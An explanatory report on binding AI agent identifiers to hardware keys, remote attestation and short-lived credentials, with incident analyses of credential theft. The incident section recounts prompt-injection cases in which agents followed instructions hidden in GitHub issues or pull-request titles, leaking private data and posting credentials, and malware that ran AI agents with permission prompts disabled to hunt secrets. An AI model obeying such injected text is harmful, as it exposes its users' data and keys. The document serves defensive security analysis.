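# Binding AI agent identifiers to hardware attestation and continuously renewed liveness tokens

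## Agent identifiers, credentials and hardware attestation: the basics

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and acts on its output, for instance by sending email, querying a database or moving money. Before other organisations' systems let it do any of this, it has to show them which agent it is. Agents usually do so with a software secret, a string of characters that works for anyone who obtains it. Engineers have proposed two remedies and often combine them. One ties the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key inside secure hardware and has the hardware sign a statement about the software that uses the key, a procedure called remote attestation. The other gives the agent a liveness token, a credential it must renew every few minutes or seconds, so that a stolen or abandoned token soon stops working.

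Both techniques are older than AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as just another workload, the industry's word for a running piece of software, and applies existing workload standards to it. The paper is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and an IETF working group has since adopted it.

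### One agent, four things to tell apart

Suppose a furniture importer runs an agent that reads invoices from a mailbox, matches each one against a purchase order and sends a payment instruction to the importer's bank. The bank's log then shows a payment by "the invoice agent", a phrase that does not distinguish between an identifier, a credential, a running instance and a responsible party.

The identifier is the name or number meant to pick out the agent. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one per agent, unique within the set of systems that a single authority vouches for. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, adds that the identifier should be an opaque string, never reassigned and separate from the display name. The importer can then rename "Invoice Agent" to "Accounts Payable" without the bank having to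 change any rules. Because an identifier isn't secret and anyone can type it into a message, it is useful only when the sender can prove a right to it.

The credential is the data that supplies this proof. An agent may use thousands of short-lived credentials under one identifier, and many agents may share one credential. According to Carleton, they share one because the employee who creates an agent is typically not allowed to issue credentials at outside services, so firms use a single credential for all the agents in an installation. The bank then cannot tell which agent made which payment.

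A running instance is one process executing on one machine. At the end of the month the importer may start twenty of them from the same configuration. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configuration of instructions and tools), the workload (the process) and the authority somebody has delegated to it, and notes that one configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. Some systems give all these instances one identifier and others give each its own, so "the same agent" can mean the same configuration or the same process.

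Another party is responsible for the payment. An agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues stress, and its authority comes from a person or an organisation. If it pays a fraudster, the bank will turn to the importer. Responsibility within the importer may be less clear. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) contend in *Who Governs the Machine?* that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. A valid credential does not show who is responsible unless somebody recorded who approved it. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes that a named human sign for every agent credential, but nobody has yet built the full design.

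### Signatures, bearer tokens and proof of possession

Nearly everything below depends on digital signatures. A program generates two large numbers together, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The owner keeps *sk* secret and makes *pk* public. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns "true" only if σ was made from that private key and that exact message. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can feasibly work out *sk* from *pk*. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain identifier. Anyone who trusts the authority's own public key can check the certificate. A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed the message, but not who used the key, on which machine, or when.

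Many credentials require no signature from the sender. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), part of the standard web services use to grant programs limited access, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. Its sample token lasts 3,600 seconds. An API key, the fixed string that many online services issue to developers, works the same way and typically lasts far longer. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because the keys are not cryptographically bound to anything and are hard for firms to replace. If the importer's agent keeps an API key in a configuration file, a thief who reads the file can send payment instructions from a laptop in another country.

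Proof of possession prevents a thief from using a stolen token on its own. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes one version. The client program generates a key pair and signs its request for a token. The server issues a token that identifies the client's public key. The client then sends the token with every later request, along with a new signature that covers the kind of request, the address it goes to, a timestamp, a unique number and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the token. The receiving service checks the signature against the public key identified in the token. A thief who has only the token cannot produce this signature because it requires the client's private key.

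The service may also require the signature to cover a nonce, an unpredictable value that the service has just chosen. Without a nonce, malicious code that gets into the client briefly can sign many proofs with future timestamps, steal them along with the token, and use them later from elsewhere. With a nonce, it cannot prepare these proofs in advance because it cannot predict the value they must cover. The nonce does not stop malicious code that stays inside the client and signs there. Fett and colleagues see "most likely no feasible defense" against this at the level of their protocol and leave it out of scope.

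Proof of possession moves the secret from the token to the private key, but a private key held in software can also be copied. A program can read it from disk or memory and leave the original in place. Signatures made with the copy are valid under the same public key, and Verify has no input that could distinguish them from the owner's. Encrypting the key on disk protects it only until the agent decrypts it to sign. The US standards agency NIST gives this lack of protection for machine identities in memory as a reason to move them into hardware. Ganesan's design can detect some copied keys with a counter that must rise with every signature. If the owner and a thief each continue from 100, the service will eventually receive a number that fails to rise. This reveals the copy only after someone has used it, and the counter doesn't detect a thief who waits until the owner has stopped signing.

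### What an HSM, a TPM and a TEE each protect

A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device that generates keys, signs on request and does not release the keys, even to the administrator of the server beside it. Many HSMs can also sign a statement that a key was generated inside the device and cannot leave it. An HSM has no information about the program sending the requests, and it signs for any program with the right access code.

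A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip or firmware component in ordinary computers. It stores keys as well, and it also keeps a record of what the machine started. The entries in this record are measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of software: fixed-length numbers that change completely if one bit of the software changes. For each new measurement *m* the TPM updates a register *R* by the rule

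*R*(new) = Hash(*R*(old) followed by *m*).

Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice. The only practical way to reach a given value is to feed in the same measurements in the same order after a restart. The TPM can sign the register's contents for an outsider. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the IETF's reference document on attestation, that a TPM depends on another component to collect the measurements, so its signed statement is only as good as the start-up software that did the measuring. A TPM also does not protect programs in the computer's main memory. Malware on the importer's server could not steal the agent's key, but it might well get the chip to sign a payment.

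A trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the agent as well as the key. The processor sets aside a region of memory, or a whole virtual machine, that the host's operator and operating system cannot read. According to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the program works on unencrypted data inside the TEE, and the data is encrypted again when it returns to main memory. The TEE and its host share the same processor and memory chips, so their separation depends on encryption and access rules. *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2023), published by an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, lists three primary attributes of a TEE: data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Code integrity means that unauthorised parties cannot replace or modify the code inside the TEE (Confidential Computing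 Consortium, 2022). A TEE can sign a statement containing a measurement of the code it loaded, and designers usually include the agent's public key in that statement to bind the key to that code.

Ganesan turns these differences into a scale that a bank could base rules on. Software keys are level 0, and an operating system's key store without hardware isolation is level 1. A TPM or similar chip on a host running ordinary unshielded software is level 2. A TEE that isolates and measures the agent's own code is level 3.

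### Remote attestation, step by step

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three main roles. The attester is the machine or environment in question, here the importer's server with the invoice agent on it. The verifier is a service that can appraise a signed statement about the attester. The relying party is whoever acts on the appraisal, here the bank. The signed statement itself is an attestation report; Birkholz and colleagues call it evidence. In a typical exchange:

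1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce.
2. A protected part of the attester takes the measurement of the agent's software and signs it, together with the nonce, using the attestation key. This key belongs to the hardware and is separate from the key with which the agent signs payments.
3. The verifier checks the signature. It relies on an endorsement, usually a certificate in which the chip's maker confirms that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip.
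4. The verifier compares the measurement with reference values, the hashes of software versions that somebody has listed as acceptable.
5. The verifier signs a result, and the bank decides by its own rules whether to accept the payment instruction.

The result can reach the bank by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester collects the result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester gives its report to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work because the attester can reuse the result, but the bank may be relying on an appraisal made some time ago.

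In a successful appraisal, the measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is any good, since even a program with a security hole has a stable hash. The maker's endorsement also covers every genuine chip of its type. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. The bank likewise needs a further link from the report to the importer's own agent, because "a genuine chip is running the approved invoice software" could describe anyone's server.

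The nonce in the first step is there because a report is only data, and data keeps. An attacker could record a report from Monday, when the server was clean, compromise the server on Tuesday and present Monday's report on Wednesday. A signature over Wednesday's nonce cannot be older than the nonce. If the verifier sent the nonce at time *t*(sent) and finishes its appraisal at *t*(appraised), it can insist that

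*t*(appraised) − *t*(sent) < threshold.

This limits the age of the signature and leaves open the age of the facts under it. If the hardware recorded the measurement at *t*(measured) and signed it at *t*(signed), the test for the measurement's own age is

(*t*(appraised) − *t*(sent)) + (*t*(signed) − *t*(measured)) < threshold,

and for the second bracket the verifier has to trust the attester's own account. Take a server that measured its software at 08:00 and signs a report at 14:00. The signature may be two seconds old when the verifier sees it, but the measurement is six hours old.

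Timestamps can replace nonces where both sides have trustworthy clocks, though Birkholz and colleagues observe that many TEEs contain no such clock. In a third method, a central distributor periodically sends everyone a new marker for the current period, which saves a round trip per report. An attacker who can delay the markers can make a verifier accept a report from a past period, even though the attacker has since taken control of the attester.

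### Five threats

An attacker can try to steal money from the importer's account in several ways, and a measure that stops one may not stop another.

The simplest attack uses a *stolen credential*. The attacker copies a token or a software key and uses it from another machine, without running the agent. Requiring proof of possession makes a copied token unusable without its key, and keeping that key in a chip that cannot export it prevents the attacker from copying the key too.

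A *clone* is a second running copy of the agent that can present the same identifier. An administrator can create one without any theft by restoring a saved virtual machine while the original is still running, and the two copies may each pay the same invoice. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without hardware binding, because anyone with the weights can run many copies of a model. Even hardware binding does not guarantee uniqueness. A key in a chip cannot move with a copy to a different machine, but two processes on one machine may both be able to use the same chip.

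An agent may also be *taken over while running*, either by malware or by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a line in a supplier's invoice might announce new bank details. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model any access to credentials, so that injected text cannot make it reveal them. However, the program around the model will still sign a transfer that the injected text has caused the model to request. Workload credentials authenticate "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, so the transfer passes every check: the key is in the right chip, the software has the right hash, and the signature is genuine.

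In a *relay attack*, the report is genuine but comes from the wrong machine. The verifier sends its nonce to a server the attacker controls. The attacker forwards the nonce to a healthy machine running the approved software, perhaps a rented one, and returns that machine's report. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker forwards it with the request. Birkholz and colleagues require a secure association between a report and the environment it describes, so that a verifier cannot mistake one environment's claims for another's. This is harder to achieve in a working network protocol.

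A *forged report* describes a state that no machine was in. Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign any measurement with any nonce, and so make an unprotected laptop pass for a sealed environment. The key may leak from the chip or from the factory. Birkholz and colleagues explain that some makers generate attestation keys outside the device and copy them in, which leaves the key unencrypted somewhere on the production site, under physical protection ranging from secure silicon to locked doors. Generating the key inside the chip reduces the risk of a leak at the factory, but the maker must still ensure that the public key it certifies belongs to the chip and was not substituted by an attacker.

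### Why a check at start-up goes stale, and what "liveness" can mean

Measurement normally happens as software loads. In the layered start-up that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the built-in code measures the boot program before starting it, the boot program does the same for the operating system, and the operating system may do the same for the application. After that the hash does not change, whatever happens to the process. If the invoice agent starts cleanly at nine and an attacker exploits a flaw in its PDF reader at half past nine, a report at ten will carry the same measurement as one at nine. The hash also leaves out much that affects an agent's behaviour, such as the invoices it has read since it started.

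Designers respond by making agents prove themselves again and again, and they describe the result as liveness. The word covers three different facts.

Liveness can mean that the credential was issued recently and will soon expire. This limits the exposure window, the longest time a credential can keep working after it should have stopped. In Carleton's draft, a platform retires an agent by ceasing to sign for it, and the agent's remaining access lasts at most as long as the outstanding signed assertion plus any access token already issued. The sample assertion in that draft is valid for 300 seconds. With a token of 3,600 seconds, as in Jones and Hardt's example, the window is 65 minutes, so shortening the assertion alone would remove at most 5 minutes. A recent credential also shows nothing about its holder, because a thief with a copied key may be able to renew it as punctually as the agent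 does.

Liveness can also mean that the process is still running. A correct signature over a fresh nonce shows that some process with access to the key is active now. It does not show that this is the same process that answered an hour earlier, or that the agent is free of an attacker's control. With a heartbeat, the controlling party instead sends a signed, time-stamped message, and the agent's credential fails without a recent copy. The heartbeat shows that the controller had not withdrawn its consent when it sent the message.

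The most demanding meaning is that somebody has checked the software's state again. A new attestation report is not enough if the hardware only signs the old measurement with a new nonce, as a TPM does when its registers still hold the values from the last start. Either something trustworthy must measure the running software again, or the machine must restart from a known image. Birkholz and colleagues mention a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces a restart unless it receives regular, fresh appraisals of the system's health. In any case, a compromise can go undetected at least until the next check, because a machine's state can change immediately after it signs a report. If the bank demands a true re-measurement every ten seconds, an attacker who gets in just after one still has almost ten seconds to send a payment.

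## Incident reports: how agents' software credentials have been stolen and misused

Agents typically keep their API keys in a configuration file, as the invoice agent does. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to tools and data. An MCP server is a small program that sends requests to one service, such as a database, on the agent's behalf, and it usually needs a credential for that service.

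### Where the secrets lie

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and used a language model to identify which credentials these servers use from their README files, which contain setup instructions. By this classification, 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens (fixed strings that carry a user's own permissions), and 8.5% use OAuth. Of the servers that take API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, named values that a program receives at start-up and normally passes on to any program it launches.

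These figures are less reliable than they look. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. Skverer also thinks the model was probably inaccurate on the yes-or-no question behind the 88%. For 26.4% of servers, it detected a mention of credentials but could not identify the type. The 88% seems to include all of these doubtful cases, since 53, 8.5 and 26.4 add up to 87.9. If none of those servers needed a credential, the share would fall to about 62%, though static secrets would still outnumber OAuth six to one.

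A server's README lists the credentials it needs but doesn't show where users store them. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that servers usually take a long-lived key from the command line or an environment variable, and that the key often comes from a configuration file that the user's AI application manages. The security firm found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database.

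Some of these files end up in public. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public GitHub with pattern-matching rules and a machine-learning filter that removes harmless look-alikes. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, up 34% in a year. That total covers all kinds of software, and the share from agents is unknown. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 unique secrets, of which 2,117 still worked when GitGuardian found them. Some of the others may also have worked, because the company cannot test keys for every service. The report attributes some of the leaks to official set-up guides that tell users to put keys directly into the configuration file.

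Leaked secrets can also stay usable for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, so they had been exposed for at least three years.

### Steering the agent: GitHub MCP and "Comment and Control"

An attacker can misuse an agent's credential without stealing it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a May 2025 demonstration in which two researchers extracted private data from a GitHub account without taking its access token, using repositories set up for the test. The user had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server. Anyone may file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the instructions, opened the user's private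 repositories and copied details from them into a proposed change on the public one. The details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub received only properly authenticated requests, from the right agent on the right machine. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". According to Willison in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attack needs access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Neither a key stored in a chip nor a token that expires in five minutes removes any of these. Invariant Labs recommends a rule outside the model that limits the agent to one repository per session. GitHub (2025) has since begun scanning for secrets in what agents send to and from public repositories through its MCP server. This can catch a token that an agent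 has been tricked into pasting, but not private data that doesn't look like a token, such as a salary.

In "Comment and Control", a 2026 demonstration, researchers stole credentials by steering coding agents that run inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automatically testing and publishing software. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers targeted Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent by hiding instructions in the titles and comments that such agents read. According to Aonan Guan's account, which ThreatCluster republished, Claude Code Security Review copied the title of a proposed change straight into the model's prompt, and the agent's process inherited all the environment variables, including the credentials that the project's maintainers had stored to run the agent. A crafted title made the agent run commands, extract credentials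 and post them as a "security finding" or a log entry. The researchers also obtained a complete API key from Gemini's agent.

The genuine agent followed instructions in an outsider's text and posted an API key in a public comment, where a thief could copy it and use it on any computer. The agent could not have posted a private key stored in hardware that does not allow export, although it could still have misused that key on its own machine.

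### Nx: tokens copied on one day and used on the next

After the Nx attack of August 2025, investigators found clear evidence that the thieves had used stolen credentials on machines other than the victims'. Nx is a popular tool for building software, and developers install it from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an attacker exploited a flaw in an automated GitHub process to obtain a token for publishing Nx, then released poisoned versions. On each machine that installed one, the malware collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. It published them under the victim's GitHub account, in a new public repository with "s1ngularity" in its name.

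GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid. Its summary reports 1,079 compromised machines, but this is the number of repositories that held at least one secret, and some users ran the malware more than once. The figure also leaves out victims whose repositories GitGuardian did not capture. Wiz, a cloud security company, puts the number of users with leaked secrets at over 1,700.

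The next day, the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. They ran a Python script and connected through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, so the tokens were plainly working far from the machines they came from. Wiz counted over 6,700 exposed repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

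The malware also looked for command-line AI agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) on victims' machines, started them with their permission prompts switched off, and asked them to list files that might hold secrets. This mostly failed. GitGuardian found that only 95 of the 366 targeted systems produced the list. Some agents refused, and Wiz observed that others searched only the Nx folder. The roughly 20,000 files that Wiz saw leak in this way contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, so nearly all the damage came from simply copying tokens and environment variables.

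### Shai-Hulud: a worm that copies credentials and also uses them on the spot

The Shai-Hulud worm automates the same kind of theft. When someone installs an infected npm package, the worm searches the machine for credentials, and if it finds one that can publish packages, it adds itself to every package the victim maintains. In the first wave in September 2025, the attackers also sent secrets out through GitHub Actions and made private repositories public, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*.

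The second wave, in November 2025, infected 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). GitGuardian found 33,185 unique secrets in the stolen data, 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine on average, so deleting a key from one configuration file would generally have left other copies. Of the 6,943 machines in GitGuardian's later count, 59% were automated build servers rather than personal computers.

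If a machine had no GitHub token, the worm also searched GitHub for an earlier victim's published secrets, took a token from them and used it to publish the new victim's secrets. It registered infected machines with GitHub Actions so that the attacker could send them commands. GitGuardian had seen no serious attempt to use this channel by 27 November, but an attacker who used it could have signed with even a hardware key in the infected machine. A week after the outbreak, more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked, according to Wiz research reported in IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025).

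By August 2026 the Shai-Hulud worm was looking specifically for credentials to AI tools, including Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), that version needs an npm token that can publish without a second login factor to spread. It lists the packages the victim may publish, downloads the latest version of each, inserts itself, raises the version number and uploads the result. It does this automatically, straight after stealing the token, so no attacker has to use the token from another computer. It also adds a start-up command to the project settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that starting a session in an infected repository can infect a developer's computer. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reported that a month later the worm was searching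 469 locations for credentials. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported that it appeared in another package, tensorlake, in October 2026.

Some outbreaks began when the attackers used a project's own release system to publish malicious packages. In May 2026 they hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of web development packages, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). In August they took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library, and added malicious code to the source. The project's release system then built and published the poisoned packages, as Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains. It used genuine credentials where they are normally used. Release systems of this kind often hold credentials that last only minutes, and Trent's *Self-Propagating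 Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) lists such credentials among the worm's usual starting points.

### Which remedy would have helped

Nobody has rerun these attacks against agents with better credentials, so the answers in the table are inferences from how each attack worked. They assume the service accepts only the hardware key or the five-minute credential, and that malware cannot copy whatever the agent uses to renew that credential. Several incidents have more than one row because their stages need different remedies.

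| Stage of the attack | Non-exportable key | Five-minute credential | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP: private data published | No help | No help | The real agent made the requests |
| Comment and Control: agent runs an outsider's commands | No help | No help | The real agent followed injected text |
| Comment and Control: later use of leaked keys | Stops it | Limits it to minutes | The thief needs a working copy |
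| Nx: private repositories made public | Stops it | Stops most of it | The attackers used copied tokens a day later |
| Shai-Hulud: tokens used on other machines | Stops it | Limits it to minutes | The thief needs a working copy |
| Shai-Hulud: worm republishes from the infected machine | Little help alone | Little help | The worm acts at once and may be able to request signatures |
| Shai-Hulud: hijacked release systems | No help | No help | The genuine system published the packages |

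Ganesan, whose paper on the Agent Authenticator collects these incidents, is more optimistic about the worm and expects the design to block it. That result depends on requiring a human to approve each publication, because the hardware key alone only prevents use from another machine. The authenticator would also not sign for programs it had not launched, but this check runs in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it.

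The assumption about renewal matters just as much, because malware that finds the renewal secret in the same folder as the token will take both. The two remedies also protect only the services that accept them. A database password in an environment variable is still as easy to copy as before, even if the agent's GitHub key is stored in a chip.

### Uncounted thefts, and no recorded clone

Ganesan chose incidents that others had analysed publicly and that illustrate different kinds of failure, so the table does not show how often each remedy would work. The GitHub MCP attack and Comment and Control were demonstrations, and much of the data on the other incidents comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

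The thefts that investigators can count are also unusual. The Nx attack and the November wave of Shai-Hulud left stolen data in public repositories, where anyone could examine it. Elastic Security Labs found that the August 2026 version encrypts the data and sends it to the attacker's own server, and uses a public repository only if it cannot find that server. Victims are often unaware of the theft. After the Nx attack, Wiz warned more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said the warning was their first sign that they had been affected. The reports also don't include the number of agents or credentials in use and at risk, so they give no rate of theft.

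None of these reports describes a cloned agent. The closest case is the Shai-Hulud worm, which used one victim's token on another victim's machine, but it copied a credential, not an agent. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that cloning is rare, since a service that checks only an API key would not notice a clone.

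## Design studies: keeping an agent's key in hardware

A key that never left its chip would have stopped the Nx attackers from using stolen credentials on their own machines the next day, but only if GitHub could recognise such a key and refuse all others. A public key looks the same whether its private half is stored in a chip or in a text file, so the agent's owner has to supply evidence of where the private key is, and someone has to check it before issuing a credential.

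### One binding from start to finish

Suppose the importer moves the invoice agent into a TEE on a rented server, and the bank agrees to accept only payment instructions signed with a key held inside that TEE. Each step below blocks at least one attack.

1. The TEE makes a key pair. The agent's program generates *sk* and *pk* in protected memory and has no function for releasing *sk*. If the importer instead generates the key on a laptop and copies it in, anyone who gets hold of the laptop's copy can sign as the agent.

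2. The verifier sends a nonce *N*. Without it, an attacker can present an old report from a TEE that no longer exists or that has since been compromised.

3. The program computes *d* = SHA-256(*pk* followed by *N*) and passes *d* to the processor, which copies it into the report's user-data field. The hardware attaches no meaning to this field but includes it in what it signs. If *pk* is missing from the field, an attacker who controls the server's network connection can send the genuine report with a different public key beside it, and the verifier will register the attacker's key as the agent's.

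4. The attestation key signs the report, including the measurement, the firmware version and *d*. Without this signature, anyone can write a report.

5. The verifier checks the report. It follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root certificate; otherwise an attacker could invent an attestation key on a laptop. It compares the measurement with the approved hash; otherwise an attacker could load a different program into a genuine TEE, and that program could print out its own private key. It requires a minimum firmware version; otherwise an attacker could run the processor on old firmware with a known flaw and use the flaw to extract keys. Finally, it recomputes *d* from the public key it received and the nonce it sent. Skipping this check would make steps 2 and 3 pointless.

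6. An issuer writes the key's thumbprint, a hash of *pk* in a standard format, into the credential. Without the thumbprint, the credential is a bearer token. The issuer must also establish that this TEE is the importer's. Otherwise an attacker could rent a server, run the approved invoice software on it and obtain a valid credential as the importer's agent.

7. At each use, the bank sends a fresh challenge and the agent signs it together with the payment instruction. If the bank skips the challenge, an attacker can resend an old signed instruction. If it asks for no signature at all, a copied credential is enough.

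The hardware signs whatever value the program submits, so the attestation report does not directly show that the key pair originated in the TEE. The verifier has to infer this from the measurement, which works only if someone has read the program's code and confirmed that it submits only keys it generated itself. If the approved program accepted a hash from an outside caller, an attacker could register any key under a valid measurement.

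In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the identifier is the SHA-256 hash of the agent's public key, so nobody can choose an identifier or claim one without the matching key. But a new key also means a new identifier. A key that cannot leave its chip is lost when the server breaks, and the bank would not recognize the replacement. ATI leaves key replacement out of its design. If the credential contains a key thumbprint instead, the issuer can put a new key under the old identifier.

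A TPM needs a different exchange, because the agent's program runs outside the chip. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, a vendor's manual, describes one for machines whose owner has already installed a device key and certificate in the TPM. The TPM creates a fresh attestation key and uses it to certify that the device key is in the same chip. The device key then signs a nonce. Finally, the verifier encrypts a credential that a TPM can open only if it holds both the attestation key and a particular endorsement key, which is built into the chip. Without this last step, an attacker could create the "attestation key" in software and use it to certify anything. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* describes a simpler method, in which the verifier relies on the endorsement key alone. The owner doesn't have to prepare each machine, but the method identifies only the chip, so somebody still has to record which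 chips belong to the importer.

### Do short-lived software certificates suffice?

Many organisations give their workloads certificates without any of this. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for doing so, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. A program usually needs a first secret to ask for others. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) explains that SPIRE removes the need to deliver that secret by observing the program and deriving its identity from what it finds.

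*SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) describes how a payments program could get its identity. An operator specifies that the program must run on an Amazon server in a certain security group, under a certain service account, from a container image with a certain ID. A helper program on each server first proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with an identity document from Amazon. When the payments program requests its identity, the helper uses the operating system and the container software to identify the calling process. If the process meets the operator's conditions, the helper generates a key pair, the central server signs a certificate, and the helper passes both to the program over a local connection. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the program receives a new key and certificate before it expires.

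Vega addresses key theft through this short life, because a thief cannot use a key after it expires. Kasselman and colleagues also make short-lived credentials their baseline for AI agents. They recommend storing keys in hardware where possible, because this makes them harder to steal, but do not require it for systems to work together.

Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, proposes a stricter software-only scheme. Every agent instance gets its own SPIFFE identifier, which is never reused after the task ends, and a five-minute token that works only with a private key the agent holds. To show the benefit, Artis considers 100 agents that finish each task in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens, and calculates that leftover tokens remain valid for a combined 21,666 hours a day. This assumes each agent completes 1,000 tasks a day, which would take more than 33 hours.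 At most 720 tasks fit into a day, which lowers the total to 15,600 hours. Both figures measure the opportunity for misuse, not how often misuse occurs.

The incidents support much of the case for software. A one-hour certificate would have expired before the Nx attackers used what they had stolen, and a developer who never handles a long-lived key cannot publish one in a configuration file. SPIRE also runs on ordinary servers. Hardware does not stop an attacker from steering the agent or requesting signatures on the infected machine, so its only added benefit may seem to be preventing the use of a stolen key in the last few minutes before it expires.

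Those minutes can be enough for an attacker, though. The Shai-Hulud worm republished itself immediately. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that early in 2026, an attacker's email caused the agent framework OpenClaw to give up private keys in under five minutes. A SPIFFE key is also easy to copy. SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs* gives a command that writes the private key and certificate to a folder. SPIFFE also allows tokens that work for anyone who holds them, but advises using certificates whenever possible because an attacker can replay tokens.

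Hardware adds protection in a few specific ways. If the key cannot leave the chip, an attacker needs access to the machine for each signature. Cutting off that access ends the misuse, except that anything already signed can still be used. A thief who copies a software key can keep signing from elsewhere until the certificate expires.

With a TEE, the check on the agent's software also no longer depends on the host's operating system. SPIRE's helper relies on that operating system to identify the calling process, so an attacker who controls the operating system can give false answers and keep collecting any identity the central server allows on that machine. As Kurtz and Krawiecka describe, an agent can then present a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. A bank that checks attestation reports itself also depends less on the importer's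 SPIRE server, which can issue any identity in its domain.

Some systems combine the two approaches. With SPIRL's TPM methods, hardware proves which machine the helper is on, and the helper can then obtain ordinary SPIFFE certificates for the programs on that machine. Unless the firm takes a further step, the keys for those certificates are still kept in normal memory. An agent's identity can therefore be called "hardware-backed" even though any administrator could copy its private key.

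### Four places to keep the key

An HSM, a TPM or a TEE can hold the agent's key. So can a SIM, the chip that identifies a phone to its network, if a phone company keeps the SIM in a data centre. The four differ mainly in what they can verify about the program requesting a signature.

| Home of the key | What it can establish about the caller | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | The caller has the right access code | Obtain the code, or take over a program that has it |
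| TPM | The request comes from this machine, which started certain software | Take over a program on the machine |
| TEE | The program holding the key has a certain hash | Exploit a flaw in that program or feed it malicious text |
| SIM in a data centre | Whatever the phone company's gateway checks | Take over an agent that passes those checks |

An HSM is a separate device, so it can serve agents that move between servers, but it does not tie the key to any one server. A TPM ties the key to one machine but can be very slow. Sambrook and Sovio, who worked at Huawei, measured 341 milliseconds per signature on an Infineon TPM, against about 1 millisecond on a software imitation of an HSM. When 20 agents used the TPM at once, a signing request took 31 seconds on average and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because the agents' five-minute sessions expired while they waited.

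Liveness tokens would lengthen the queue for the chip. If every agent had to renew its credential every few seconds with a signature from the same chip, working agents would lose their authorisation just because the chip was busy. A TEE avoids this bottleneck because it signs on the main processor, but researchers have extracted keys from some TEEs.

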